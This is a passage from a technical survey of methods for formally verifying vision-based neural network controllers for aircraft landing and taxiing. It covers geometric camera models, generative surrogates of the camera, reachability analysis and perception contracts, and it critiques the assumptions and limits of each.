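Santa Cruz and Shoukry wanted to give a standard verifier a single network that maps the aircraft's state to the control action. The landing controller was already a ReLU network, so they had to model the camera as one too. But the camera model divides by Z, which a ReLU network can only approximate. They moved the division outside the network by changing coordinates, describing the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image instead of by pitch, altitude and distance. The conversion is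 reversible, so a property proved in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones.

Drawing the line is then a matter of signs. A runway line crosses one side of a pixel if the line's ends fall on opposite sides of that pixel edge, and the edge's two corners fall on opposite sides of the line. A weighted sum of the new coordinates shows by its sign on which side a point falls. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and two ReLUs compute an absolute value:

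|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

For a = 3 and b = −2, the sign test gives 1 on the left and 5 on the right, so the two points are on opposite sides of the line. Testing all four sides of a pixel takes 68 ReLUs per line, so testing the whole image against both lines takes about 35,000. The camera and the runway determine the weights of these neurons, so they are not trained.

In the first step of the closed-loop proof, Santa Cruz and Shoukry left out the details of the network. They divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and calculated where the aircraft could go from each one in a tenth of a second. They assumed that the control action anywhere in a cube differs from the action at its centre by at most μ, and found that the aircraft still met the specification for μ up to 1.1. The verifier then checked, cube by cube, whether the combined network stays within that limit, and the network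 passed. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take 3.6 days. The run times in the paper are for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500.

The proof shows only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe state, an altitude of 200 m with a steep pitch of 1 radian, for 20 steps. At 25 metres per second, that is two seconds of flight, or 50 m of travel. It does not show that the aircraft reaches the runway. The work is valuable for its construction, which gives the verifier an exact formula for the camera where other studies use a learned one.

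### Positions from which the picture is the same

A camera cannot register very small movements. With a focal length of 100 pixels, an edge 10 m ahead moves by one pixel for every 10 cm that the aircraft moves sideways. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, used this limit to avoid analysing the network. They divide space into image-invariant regions, sets of positions from which the camera records identical images. The network produces the same output for identical images, so running it once gives its output for the whole region, and its size and activation functions hardly matter.

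Their scenes consist of coloured triangles. As long as every visible corner stays in its pixel, and so does every point where an edge leaves the picture, the image stays the same. For a corner at sideways position x and distance Z, seen from sideways position p, staying in pixel column a means

a ≤ f (x − p) / Z < a + 1

Multiplying by Z turns this into linear inequalities, which constraint solvers handle well. A corner 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left stays in its column while p is between −10 and 0 cm. Another corner, 25 m ahead and 1.2 m to the right, stays in its column while p is between −5 and 20 cm. Both conditions hold only over a strip 5 cm wide, and adding more corners makes the regions smaller.

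The algorithm picks a position in the starting area, computes its region, removes that region and repeats until none of the starting area is left. For each region, it renders one image, runs the network on it, moves the region according to the network's output and checks the path for obstacles. It then divides the moved regions into new ones and repeats these steps until all of them have reached the target. It reports "safe" if every path is safe and "unsafe" otherwise, and this answer is exact for the modelled scene.

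Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that follows a road using 49 × 49 colour images and can go left, straight on or right. The camera always faced the same way. The starting area was usually a cube 1 cm on a side, and the target lay 9.5 m ahead. Because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, the basic algorithm exceeded its 30-minute limit on most of the larger scenes. An improved version groups regions that lead to the same command and traces any apparent collision back to the start to check whether it is real. It proved a 36-edge scene safe in 3 minutes and a 636-edge scene safe in 28 minutes. With 786 edges, the constraint solver timed out until the researchers cut the starting cube to a quarter of its size.

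TaxiNet's nominal operating regime allows starting points anywhere in a strip 16 m wide and 2,000 m long, which contains 320 million squares of 1 cm. At 3 minutes per square, verifying the whole strip for a single heading would take about 1,800 years.

The regions may be more useful for finding failures. In seven scenes where collisions were rare, a search based on the regions found some, while random simulation found none in 30 minutes. In two scenes where collisions were common, random simulation found more than the search did.

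### Estimators designed around an error bound

Designers can also use this geometry to build an estimator whose error has a proven limit. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) placed two filters around an ordinary trained network. They divided the possible states into small regions and used their runway model to find, for each region, every pixel that a runway edge could touch. The first filter uses those pixels as a mask, which blanks out buildings and other clutter elsewhere in the image. The second checks whether the remaining pixels form lines that the region allows. The regions that pass both filters make up a certified set of states. The system uses the network's estimate if it falls inside this set, and otherwise uses the centre of the set.

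This guarantee assumes that other objects in view stay clear of the runway lines in the image and that none resembles a runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that a chance resemblance becomes less likely as the target becomes more intricate, but their target is simple, just two straight lines. A painted side strip like the one that misled Chakraborty and Bansal's network in simulation could break this assumption.

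Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, used more detailed targets, such as the standard runway markings, and estimated all six numbers that define the camera's pose. Before any image arrives, their method divides the possible poses into boxes and calculates which pixels could be lit from at least one pose in each box. If an image has a lit pixel that isn't among those calculated for a box, the method rules out that box, unless noise could explain the pixel. It then uses the positions of the marking's corners to narrow the poses in the remaining boxes. The final set of poses is certain to contain the true one if no more than a fixed number of pixels are wrong. The method can also allow for inexact camera settings and marking dimensions, but it assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the edges of the markings.

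Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, sought a single limit on a network's error for every pose in a range. They built an image generator whose weights come from the camera and the marking, trained a pose network on its images, and tested that network on a dense grid of poses. A theorem extends the result to the poses between the grid points:

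error ≤ ε + (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1)

ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid step. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ how fast the estimate changes with the image. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. If δ is large, no network can do well. Symmetrical targets cause this problem, and Santa Cruz and colleagues had to exclude the orientations from which their targets look the same.

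Their runway target was a scale model of a threshold marking, 0.3 m by 0.1 m, at distances between 1.2 and 4 m. The grid had 5.83 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5° apart. The largest errors on the grid were 1.96 m in position and 24.5° in angle, within the certified limits of 2.03 m and 31.5°.

These limits are too loose to be useful. The allowed positions extend 0.6 m to each side, 0.6 m up and down, and 1.4 m forwards and backwards from the middle of the range. An estimator that ignored the image and always reported the middle would never be wrong by more than 1.64 m or 20°. For the other target, a road sign, the certified limits of 0.43 m and 21.8° are better than guessing without the image. The runway network is also usually much more accurate than its limit suggests, with median errors of 0.13 m and 2.5°.

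The certificate also has a gap between grid points. The calculation uses δ = 0 because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, but small movements between grid points do leave the image unchanged. It also uses L₁ = 1, although an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel from 0 to 1. The test poses came from the same grid, so the tests cannot reveal a problem between its points. The gap probably has little effect on the numbers. An L₁ five times as large would raise the limit only from 2.03 to 2.11 m, since nearly all of the limit comes from the network's error on the grid.

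Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their network with classical methods that match known corners and solve for the pose. On 10,000 runway poses, the best classical method had a median position error of 0.02 m, but it returned no usable answer for 11% of them. The network returned an answer for every pose. For a landing system, a method that is usually very accurate and detects its own failures could well be the better choice.

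### Light, rubber, crossings and slopes

Geometric proofs handle changes in viewpoint well, and they can cover known markings from every position in a range, which simulated runs and brightness proofs cannot do. They cover other changes to the runway image only if someone adds those changes to the model.

Durand and colleagues' method keeps the lighting as it was in the recorded image. A uniform brightness shift b would be easy to add, because adding b to a linear bound leaves it linear. A contrast change would be harder, because it would multiply two unknowns. As the viewpoint changes, the homography correctly moves a building's shadow with the ground. It would also keep the aircraft's own shadow, which misled TaxiNet, fixed to the runway, although that shadow should move with the aircraft.

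The methods that use images of 0s and 1s still depend on light, because an earlier step has to decide which pixels count as marking. No single brightness threshold can do this when shaded paint is darker than sunlit runway. Santa Cruz and colleagues used an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and produced each image by averaging ten frames and applying a threshold. Their proof begins after that step. They state that the guarantee does not cover a global change in illumination or a large object that blocks the view.

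These proofs handle tyre marks and worn paint slightly better. The homography correctly moves marks already in a recorded image, because they lie flat on the runway, but the proof does not cover marks that appear later. The pose network of Santa Cruz and colleagues tolerates any set of wrong pixels up to a fixed number, even if they are all in one place. A hundred wrong pixels add only 4 mm to the error limit, but that limit is already looser than a blind guess, so the tolerance means little. Ladner and colleagues can allow for a stripe whose end is uncertain by some centimetres, but rubber that hides the edge of a stripe breaks their assumption about noise.

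None of these studies modelled a runway crossing, though doing so would mostly require drawing more shapes, since the image generators can combine any number of polygons. The identical-image test could be valuable there even without a trained network, because a designer could use it to find out in advance where a single image is not enough.

The formula itself is inaccurate on uneven ground. Suppose the runway slopes down by 1%, so that 50 m ahead it is half a metre lower than flat ground would be. For the camera 2 m up, that part of the runway appears 5 rows below the centre of the image, where flat ground would be only 40 m away. If the camera moves 1 m sideways, that part shifts by 2 pixels instead of the predicted 2.5. Durand and colleagues limit their method to mostly flat scenes in which nothing blocks the view.

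Santa Cruz and Shoukry wrote in 2022 that their framework could not handle image noise and that the computation it needs grows with the number of pixels. They planned to add uncertainty about the camera and the environment, shapes more complex than two lines, and wind. The later work on estimators has partly achieved the first two. Habeeb and colleagues explain that adding three angles to the state would let the camera turn with the vehicle, and they suggest using ranges of images to reduce the number of regions. They also propose building triangle models of real places with existing reconstruction software. Such a model of a runway would include the cracks, patches and rubber present on the day of the survey, and each of these would add corners and make the regions smaller.

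## Proofs over images made by a learned model of the camera

A geometric formula for the camera's images requires a model of everything in view, but a trained image generator can replace that formula. In 2021, Katz and colleagues used one to prove that a small perception network guides a taxiing aircraft to the centre of the runway. Later studies have tried to make such proofs tighter and the generated images more realistic.

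### Replacing the camera with a generator

This generator, the surrogate, takes as inputs the state and a few latent variables, extra numbers that change the image while the state stays the same. In the notation of the closed loop, it replaces the unknown function h with

image = g(p, θ, z)

where z stands for the latent variables. Unlike h, g is a formula that a computer can work with, because it is a neural network with known weights. Its output has the same size as the perception network's input, so the two can be joined end to end. With two latent variables, the joined network N(g(p, θ, z)) has only four inputs, and a verifier can bound its output by cutting their ranges into pieces.

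Suppose a camera has only two pixels and the surrogate has learned these formulas:

left = 0.5 + 0.05p + 0.02z and right = 0.5 − 0.05p

If the perception network computes p̂ = 10 (left − right), the joined network computes p + 0.2z. With z between −0.8 and 0.8, the estimate is within 0.16 m of the truth at every position on the runway. Local robustness cannot express this property because it fixes one correct answer. The error bound depends on the range of z, and would rise to 0.4 m if z could reach 2.

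Katz and colleagues trained their surrogate as a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a state and randomly drawn latent variables into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The latent variables have no assigned meaning, but through training they come to represent whatever differs between recorded images of the same state.

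### The 2021 proof for TinyTaxiNet

The perception network in this proof, TinyTaxiNet, derives from the small network that Julian and colleagues stress-tested in 2020. That network's designers gave it only 32 ReLUs so that verifiers could analyse it quickly.

Before the image reaches the network, the software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resizes the picture to 128 × 256 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then divides the picture into 128 boxes of 16 × 16 pixels and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box. Finally, it shifts all 128 values by the same amount so that their average is 0.5.

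These steps remove some of the variation that makes runway images hard to verify. The last step cancels any uniform shift in brightness. A tyre mark changes a box's value only if it darkens some of the 16 brightest pixels, so rubber on bare runway matters much less than rubber on paint. But a patch of glare can determine a box's value by covering just a sixteenth of it.

Katz and colleagues built the surrogate from 10,000 X-Plane images reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. They first trained a convolutional GAN and then trained a smaller, plain network to imitate it, because the smaller one was easier to verify. The smaller network had two latent variables, which they restricted to the range from −0.8 to 0.8. A narrower range makes a proof easier, but the proof covers less because the range leaves out the generator's more extreme images.

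The method divides the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculates bounds on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables. The method then uses the equations of motion to convert those bounds into a box of next states, and marks every cell that the box touches as reachable.

One cell can be worked by hand. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, who later repeated the proof, describe a grid that extends 11 m to either side of the centreline and 30° in either direction. Each cell is then 17 cm wide and covers 0.47° of heading. Take the cell with crosstrack errors from 2.06 to 2.23 m and heading errors from 0° to 0.47°, and suppose the verifier has put the crosstrack estimate between 1.6 and 2.7 m and the heading estimate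 between −0.5° and 1°. The controller's formula gives

lowest φ = −0.74 × 2.7 − 0.44 × 1 = −2.44°

highest φ = −0.74 × 1.6 + 0.44 × 0.5 = −0.96°

Every angle in this range turns the aircraft towards the centreline. The controller updates the steering once a second and holds it for 20 time steps of 0.05 s. At 5 metres per second with 5 m between the wheels, the heading changes by almost exactly φ in that second, so the final heading is between −2.44° and about −0.5°. Summing the sideways movement over the 20 steps gives a lowest crosstrack error of 1.96 m and a highest that is just under 1 mm above its starting value.

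This box touches three columns and five rows of cells, so the method marks 15 cells as reachable. Five of them are included only because of that last millimetre. The next step starts from all 15 cells, including the parts the box did not touch.

Katz and colleagues started with crosstrack errors of up to 10 m and heading errors of up to 10°. The reachable set shrank and settled near the centreline within 16 seconds. Cai and colleagues repeated the method from the same starting set and found that this took 22 seconds. Once the set stops changing, no later state can fall outside it, so the result holds for as long as the aircraft keeps taxiing.

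The safety limit was the edge of the runway, 10 m from the centreline, which is much looser than Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. No network can keep the aircraft within even this limit from every state in the starting set, because an aircraft that starts at the edge and points 10° outwards crosses it in the first time step. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway therefore applies only to starting states that leave it room to turn.

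The images came from 200 m of a single runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. On a fixed stretch under fixed light, two images of the same state can differ mainly in the distance along the runway, which determines where the painted dashes appear. This variation matters because Julian and colleagues found their network weakest in the gaps between dashes. The proof allows the latent variables to change freely at every step, so it covers even runs in which the dashes jump around. It does not cover dusk, cloud, rain or the movement of the aircraft's shadow through the afternoon.

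### Why this proof and TaxiNet's failures do not conflict

A year before this proof, Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet met Boeing's requirement in only about half of their simulated runs and left the runway in almost a tenth. The proof seems to contradict that finding, but the two studies examined different systems under different conditions:

| | Proof | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | TinyTaxiNet, 8 × 16 greyscale images | TaxiNet, 360 × 200 colour images |
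| Source of images | Surrogate trained on X-Plane images | X-Plane itself |
| Stretch of runway | 200 m | Starts along 2,000 m, including a crossing |
| Light and weather | Left to future work | 6 am to 6 pm, six cloud types, rain |
| Starting heading error | Up to 10° | Up to 30° |
| Limit | 10 m | 1.5 m, after 10 seconds of grace |

The failed runs and the proof do not contradict each other. TinyTaxiNet might also fail at a runway crossing or at 7 am under dark cloud, but the surrogate never learned to generate those scenes, so the proof cannot show whether it would. The 400 random runs by Julian and colleagues are some evidence that a network of this kind works under cloud, but they all took place between 9 am and 3 pm.

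### Composition and unrolling

The hand-worked cell loses precision in two ways, and Cai and colleagues set out to reduce both. The first, which they call one-step error, arises because the method combines the largest crosstrack error in the cell with the weakest steering in the range, although a network that works properly steers harder when the aircraft is further from the centerline. The second, multi-step error, comes from rounding each box up to whole cells before the next step.

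To reduce one-step error, they use composition, analysing the surrogate, the perception network, the controller and the equations of motion as one unit. They first added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the result. This failed because the tool's early bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they passed 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They then switched to a method that computes the joined network's output exactly and records how each output depends on the starting state. From one test cell, the original method found 18 reachable cells after one step, and the composed method found 13.

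Unrolling addresses multi-step error by joining two or more control periods into one larger network and rounding to cells only at the end. After two steps from the same test cell, the original method reached 55 cells, composition alone reached 40, and composition with two-step unrolling reached 25. From the full starting set, the three methods settled on sets of 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively.

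The smaller sets can determine whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. When they replaced the network with a less thoroughly trained one, the original method failed and both of theirs succeeded. The system was safe under the surrogate model of the camera in both cases, so the proofs failed because the calculations were too imprecise. But the more precise two-step method took 3,955 machine-hours to analyse all the taxiing cells, compared with 51 for the one-step method.

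They also tried a harder task, in which a car must brake to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to the obstacle and the speed, and the controller reads a 32 × 32 image 20 times a second. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The surrogate had four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01.

One-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is 60 m from the obstacle and almost stationary. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 cm in one control period, but this is enough to touch the next cell, so the method treats that whole cell as reachable and repeats the step from there. The set of possible positions therefore advances 0.6 m every twentieth of a second, or 12 metres per second, until it reaches the obstacle. Three-step unrolling proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulation found collisions from 3,463 cells, and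 3,868 remained undecided.

Slowing the controller to 10 updates a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, and slowing it to five reduced the share to 3.5%, because the analysis rounds less often. The slower controllers were slightly worse at braking, and simulations found a few per cent more unsafe cells. Choosing the controller with the most proved cells could therefore produce a less safe car.

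### Surrogates without latent variables

Latent variables also make reachable sets larger. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, so their surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. A world model is any network that has learned to generate what a system would observe.

The training minimises a sum of two errors:

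L = (image error) + λ (C(ĝ) − C(i))²

Here i is the recorded image, ĝ is the generated image and C is the controller that takes an image as input. The second term penalises a generated image that leads to a different control action from the recorded one, even if it looks right. Geng and colleagues tested the method on a car-braking task and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not on taxiing.

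The average squared pixel error was 3 to 17 times smaller than with a GAN surrogate analysed by the same verifier, and the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. A further experiment separated the effects of the two changes. On the pole-balancing task, removing the latent variables accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the reachable sets. The control term mattered more for realistic behaviour. When the task was to drive a car up a hill, runs with the surrogate differed from runs with the original images by 3.05% of the state range without the control term and 0.07% with it.

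Setting the control term's weight λ very high made the images up to 11 times less accurate, even though the runs still matched, because the surrogate reproduced only the features that this controller used. Geng and colleagues therefore chose a small λ. Anyone who retrains the perception network would still have to recheck the surrogate, since the new network may respond to parts of the image that the old one ignored.

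Generating one image per state works in these exercises because the state nearly determines the image, but on a runway it doesn't. Suppose a patch of paint has a brightness of 0.8 in half the training images, and rubber darkens it to 0.1 in the other half. The single value with the smallest average squared error is 0.45, which matches neither. Giving dark pixels more weight, as Geng and colleagues do, only moves that value closer to 0.1. A proof over such a surrogate would cover neither the clean runway nor the rubber-darkened one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly under large lighting variations.

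### Making the sun's height a latent variable

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the latent variables but giving them a physical meaning. Their stochastic world model takes a measured quantity as input, which for the car-braking task is the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. In a GAN, nobody can say which conditions a latent range of −0.8 to 0.8 represents.

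The training data are 13,056 colour images from 240 runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, each labelled with the car's distance and speed and the sun's altitude. The model learned by ordinary supervised training to reproduce each image from those three numbers. Distance and speed, which make up the state, enter at the first layer and determine the layout of the scene. Altitude enters near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel (a map of one learned visual pattern) and then the finished image. Training takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

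This design suits overall changes in light better than moving shadows. For a fixed state, changing the sun's altitude can strengthen or weaken the model's eight learned patterns but cannot move them across the image. The model could therefore fade a shadow in and out, but it could only approximate one that moves steadily, as the aircraft's shadow did in TaxiNet's afternoon failures.

Akinwande and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing generated images with recorded ones set aside for testing. RMSE is the root mean square pixel error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better. SSIM, or structural similarity, measures how closely shapes and edges match, and identical images score 1.

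| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Smaller GAN used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
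| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention layers | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is convincing, because the smaller GAN was trained on all 10,000 images, including the test images, and still did worse. The braking comparison is less fair to the GANs, because the test images came from the same recording sessions as the world model's training images, while the GANs were trained on other data. The colour world model was also given the sun's true altitude for each test image, while the GANs' latent variables were set to the middle of their ranges.

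For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues measured only the fidelity of their models and proved nothing new. The models used the 2021 images, which have no recorded sun angles, so the models' latent variables have no physical meaning. None of these studies includes a proof about a runway over a range of sun heights.

For braking, they first used simulation to search each cell for collisions. They then computed reachable sets forwards from the remaining cells, splitting them where the bounds were too loose. If that was not enough, they worked backwards from the collision to show that the car could not reach it from an intermediate step.

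| Surrogate | Study | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The hours are only roughly comparable, because the first study used a mixture of machines and its appendix attributes the 374 hours to a slower controller. On the greyscale GAN, the newer method needed less than 10 hours for the 2,669 cells that had already been proved, and spent nearly all its time on the rest. Backward analysis decided 3,774 of the verified cells on the GAN and 4,216 on the colour world model. Unrolling several steps at once decided only three cells on the GAN and none on the world model, and Akinwande and colleagues did not yet know why. They had not yet analysed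 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells, and estimated that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

More than a third of the cells are falsified, mostly because they include states where the car is too close to stop in time. At full braking, the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from its top speed of 30 metres per second. In about 31% of the state space, no controller could avoid a collision. At most a few hundred of the 3,498 falsified colour cells can result from the network's errors.

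The choice of perception network also affects how much computation verification takes. In 10 GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with a convolutional network, whose average distance error was 0.384 m. In the same time, it verified only 10 cells with a much larger network that uses attention layers and had an average error of 0.166 m. The colour results above are for the convolutional network, which is less accurate but easier to verify.

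### From the surrogate to the real camera

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover only images the surrogate can generate. If the aircraft's camera records an image that the surrogate cannot produce, the proof does not cover the network's response to it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the surrogate does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

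Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state exactly what would close the gap. They assume that for every state s and every environment condition e, some value of z satisfies

‖h(s, e) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

If every image the camera could record lies within a distance ε of some generated image, a verifier can allow for every image within ε of a generated one, and the reachable set it computes is sure to contain the real reachable set. The proof takes one step at a time. If the computed set contains the aircraft's real state now, the verifier also allows for the real image, and therefore for the real steering command and the next real state.

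The theorem is sound, but the assumption is hard to establish. Ma and colleagues check it empirically on recorded images, which cannot cover every state and condition. Their final guarantee is also partly statistical, because it covers every value of the latent variables but only a random sample of starting states. If 1,000 sampled starts all pass, then with 95% confidence at least 95.7% of all starts are safe. They applied the method to taxiing in X-Plane and trained the surrogate on 20,000 images.

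Katz and colleagues respond with a recall measure, which evaluates how much of the set of plausible images the generator can produce. One way to measure recall is to take recorded images with known states, search the latent variables for the generated image closest to each, and count how many have a close match. This is a good test for gaps. For example, a generator that learned to draw dashes in only half of their possible positions would score badly, even if every image it drew looked perfect.

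But recall depends on the recorded images, which all came from the same 200 m of runway. A perfect score would not show that the surrogate can generate images of the runway at dusk. Recall also measures only the share of recorded images that have a close match, whereas a proof is meant to hold for every case. At one image per second and a recall of 99%, the camera would record an image without a close match about once every 100 seconds, and a shadow could cause several in a row.

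Fidelity scores, the second reply, measure how closely generated images match recorded ones, but they are averages. The best taxiing model's RMSE of 0.032 could come from images with one pixel wrong by 0.36 and the other 127 exactly right. Small errors across the whole image can also matter. Julian and colleagues pushed an aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, which is less than the surrogate's typical error.

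The comparison makes the surrogate look worse than it is, because those disturbances came from a verifier's search for the most harmful ones. A surrogate's errors are not selected for harm, and random disturbances of similar size did not cause a failure. The fidelity test also left the latent variables at the middle of their ranges, and other values might match the recorded images better. Still, the theorem of Ma and colleagues has to cover the worst image within ε. For the network that Julian and his co-authors tested, an ε of 0.028 per pixel would already be too large to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

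The third reply is to use physically meaningful latent variables, which improve what a proof can claim. An engineer can compare "safe for every sun altitude from 0° to 90°" with the operational design domain, and a camera operator can check whether a flight falls within that range. However, the surrogate may still render a low sun badly. The braking study's images also came from a single simulated town map, and sun altitude was the model's only latent variable, so the claim does not cover cloud or fog.

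Statistics can also link the surrogate to the real system. The first version of the study by Geng and colleagues compared runs with the surrogate to runs with the original images, and used the differences to calculate a margin that a new run would stay within with a chosen probability. The laboratory's announcement, Safe Autonomous Systems @ University of Florida's *New preprint*, reported that this had transferred the guarantees to the real image-based system. The revised version drops that claim, certifies only the surrogate, and leaves the transfer to future work.

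A counterexample found with the surrogate is easier to check in X-Plane than a proof. If the verifier finds a starting state from which the surrogate's aircraft leaves the runway, a tester can run X-Plane from the same state to see whether the aircraft leaves the runway there too. If the surrogate was wrong, the tester has wasted only one run, but a proof that relies on a faulty surrogate could miss a real failure.

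No latent variable in any of these studies represents a tyre mark. In principle, a researcher could add one by drawing marks with the X-Plane plugin of Fremont and colleagues, recording each mark's position, length and darkness with the image, and training a surrogate on this data. The position would have to enter at the first layer, along with the state, because the late layers can change how strongly a pattern appears but not where it is. A single mark needs four more inputs. Dividing each of their ranges into ten would turn 16,384 cells into 164 million, which would take 58 years of machine time at the speed of the one-step taxiing analysis. Leaving the ranges whole would keep the number of cells at 16,384, but the steering bounds for each cell would then have to allow for a mark anywhere in view, including on top of the dash that the network relies on.

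## Measured error bounds and the lighting under which landing is safe

Surrogate proofs depend on a learned copy of the camera, and nobody can guarantee that the copy matches the real camera. Another approach leaves images out of the proof. Engineers run the real perception software under many conditions and measure how far its estimates are from the true values. They then prove that the aircraft stays safe as long as the errors stay within the measured bound.

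### Perception contracts

A bound of this kind is a perception contract if it is tight enough to prove the whole system safe. Li and colleagues define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates. Over a stated set of states and environment conditions, it has to meet two requirements:

- **Conformance:** whatever the state x and the environment condition, the estimate lies in M(x).
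- **Correctness:** the aircraft meets its specification even if the controller receives the least favourable estimate in M(x) at every step.

A very wide bound makes conformance easy and correctness impossible, and a very narrow one does the reverse.

With errors of up to 0.7 m in the crosstrack estimate and 1° in the heading estimate, the taxiing controller keeps an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, within about 1.31 m of it. This bound follows from the equations of motion and holds however the errors vary from step to step. A contract that allows these errors is therefore correct for Boeing's 1.5 m limit. Raising the allowed crosstrack error to 1 m would make the contract incorrect, because constant errors of 1 m and 1° in the same direction push the aircraft 1.59 m off the centreline.

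The correctness calculation uses only the contract, the controller and the equations of motion, so the size of the network doesn't affect it. Conformance concerns only the camera and the perception software. If engineers retrain the network and its errors still fit the old contract, they can keep the correctness proof.

Engineers have to measure the errors at every state the aircraft can reach, yet they use those measurements to work out which states it can reach. Li and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because the measured region can be a crude overestimate. In the taxiing example, engineers could measure errors out to 8 m from the centreline, then use the contract to show that the aircraft never goes beyond 1.31 m.

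The proof goes one step at a time, like the surrogate theorem of Ma and colleagues. If the computed reachable set contains the true state and lies inside the measured region, conformance guarantees that the estimate is in M(x), so the set also contains the next true state. The proof never assumes that the aircraft is safe.

### How DaRePC searches for safe conditions

No useful contract is likely to hold in all lighting. Li and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, DaRePC, that looks for a set of conditions in which one does. It needs a set of starting states, a range of environment conditions, a specification, and one nominal condition under which the aircraft can land safely. It then repeats these steps:

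1. Sample states and environment conditions at random, run the perception software on the resulting images, and record the estimates.
2. Fit a contract to the samples. One regression predicts the typical estimate at each state, which becomes the centre of M(x). A second finds a radius around that centre that covers a chosen share of the samples.
3. Compute the reachable set, with the contract standing in for the perception software.
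4. If the reachable set always stays within the safe region, accept the contract for those starting states. If at some moment it lies entirely outside, report a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states in two, remove environment conditions under which the estimates were poor, and return to step 1.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends with a contract or a counterexample under two assumptions. The first is that the contract converges to the software's actual estimates as the conditions narrow to the nominal one. The second is that the system is not exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. To test the first assumption, they compared contracts after zero, three and six rounds of narrowing, and found that each later contract lay inside the one before.

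### The landing study

They applied DaRePC to a simulated aircraft that descends towards a runway on a 3° slope at 10 metres per second, starting 2,300 m away and 120 m up. The perception software is the actual code of a prototype landing system and, like Boeing's system, estimates the aircraft's pose from key points on the runway. Li and colleagues describe this code as well beyond what network verifiers can handle. The specification is a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, and an aircraft that leaves them has to abandon the approach.

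The environment condition consisted of ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the sun's angle relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (−6° to 34°). The nominal condition was an ambient light of 1.0 and an angle of 0. The aircraft's starting position was within a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, and its initial heading was within 0.06° of the runway's direction.

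After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a contract that passed the correctness check, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to it. The set of lighting conditions that remained has an irregular shape:

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Most angles | Many conditions removed |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.4 rad (14° to 23°) | Reliable, because the sun compensates for the dim light |
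| 0.95 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 0.4 rad (14° to 23°) | Poor, because glare hides the key points |
| Above 1.15 | Most angles | Many conditions removed |

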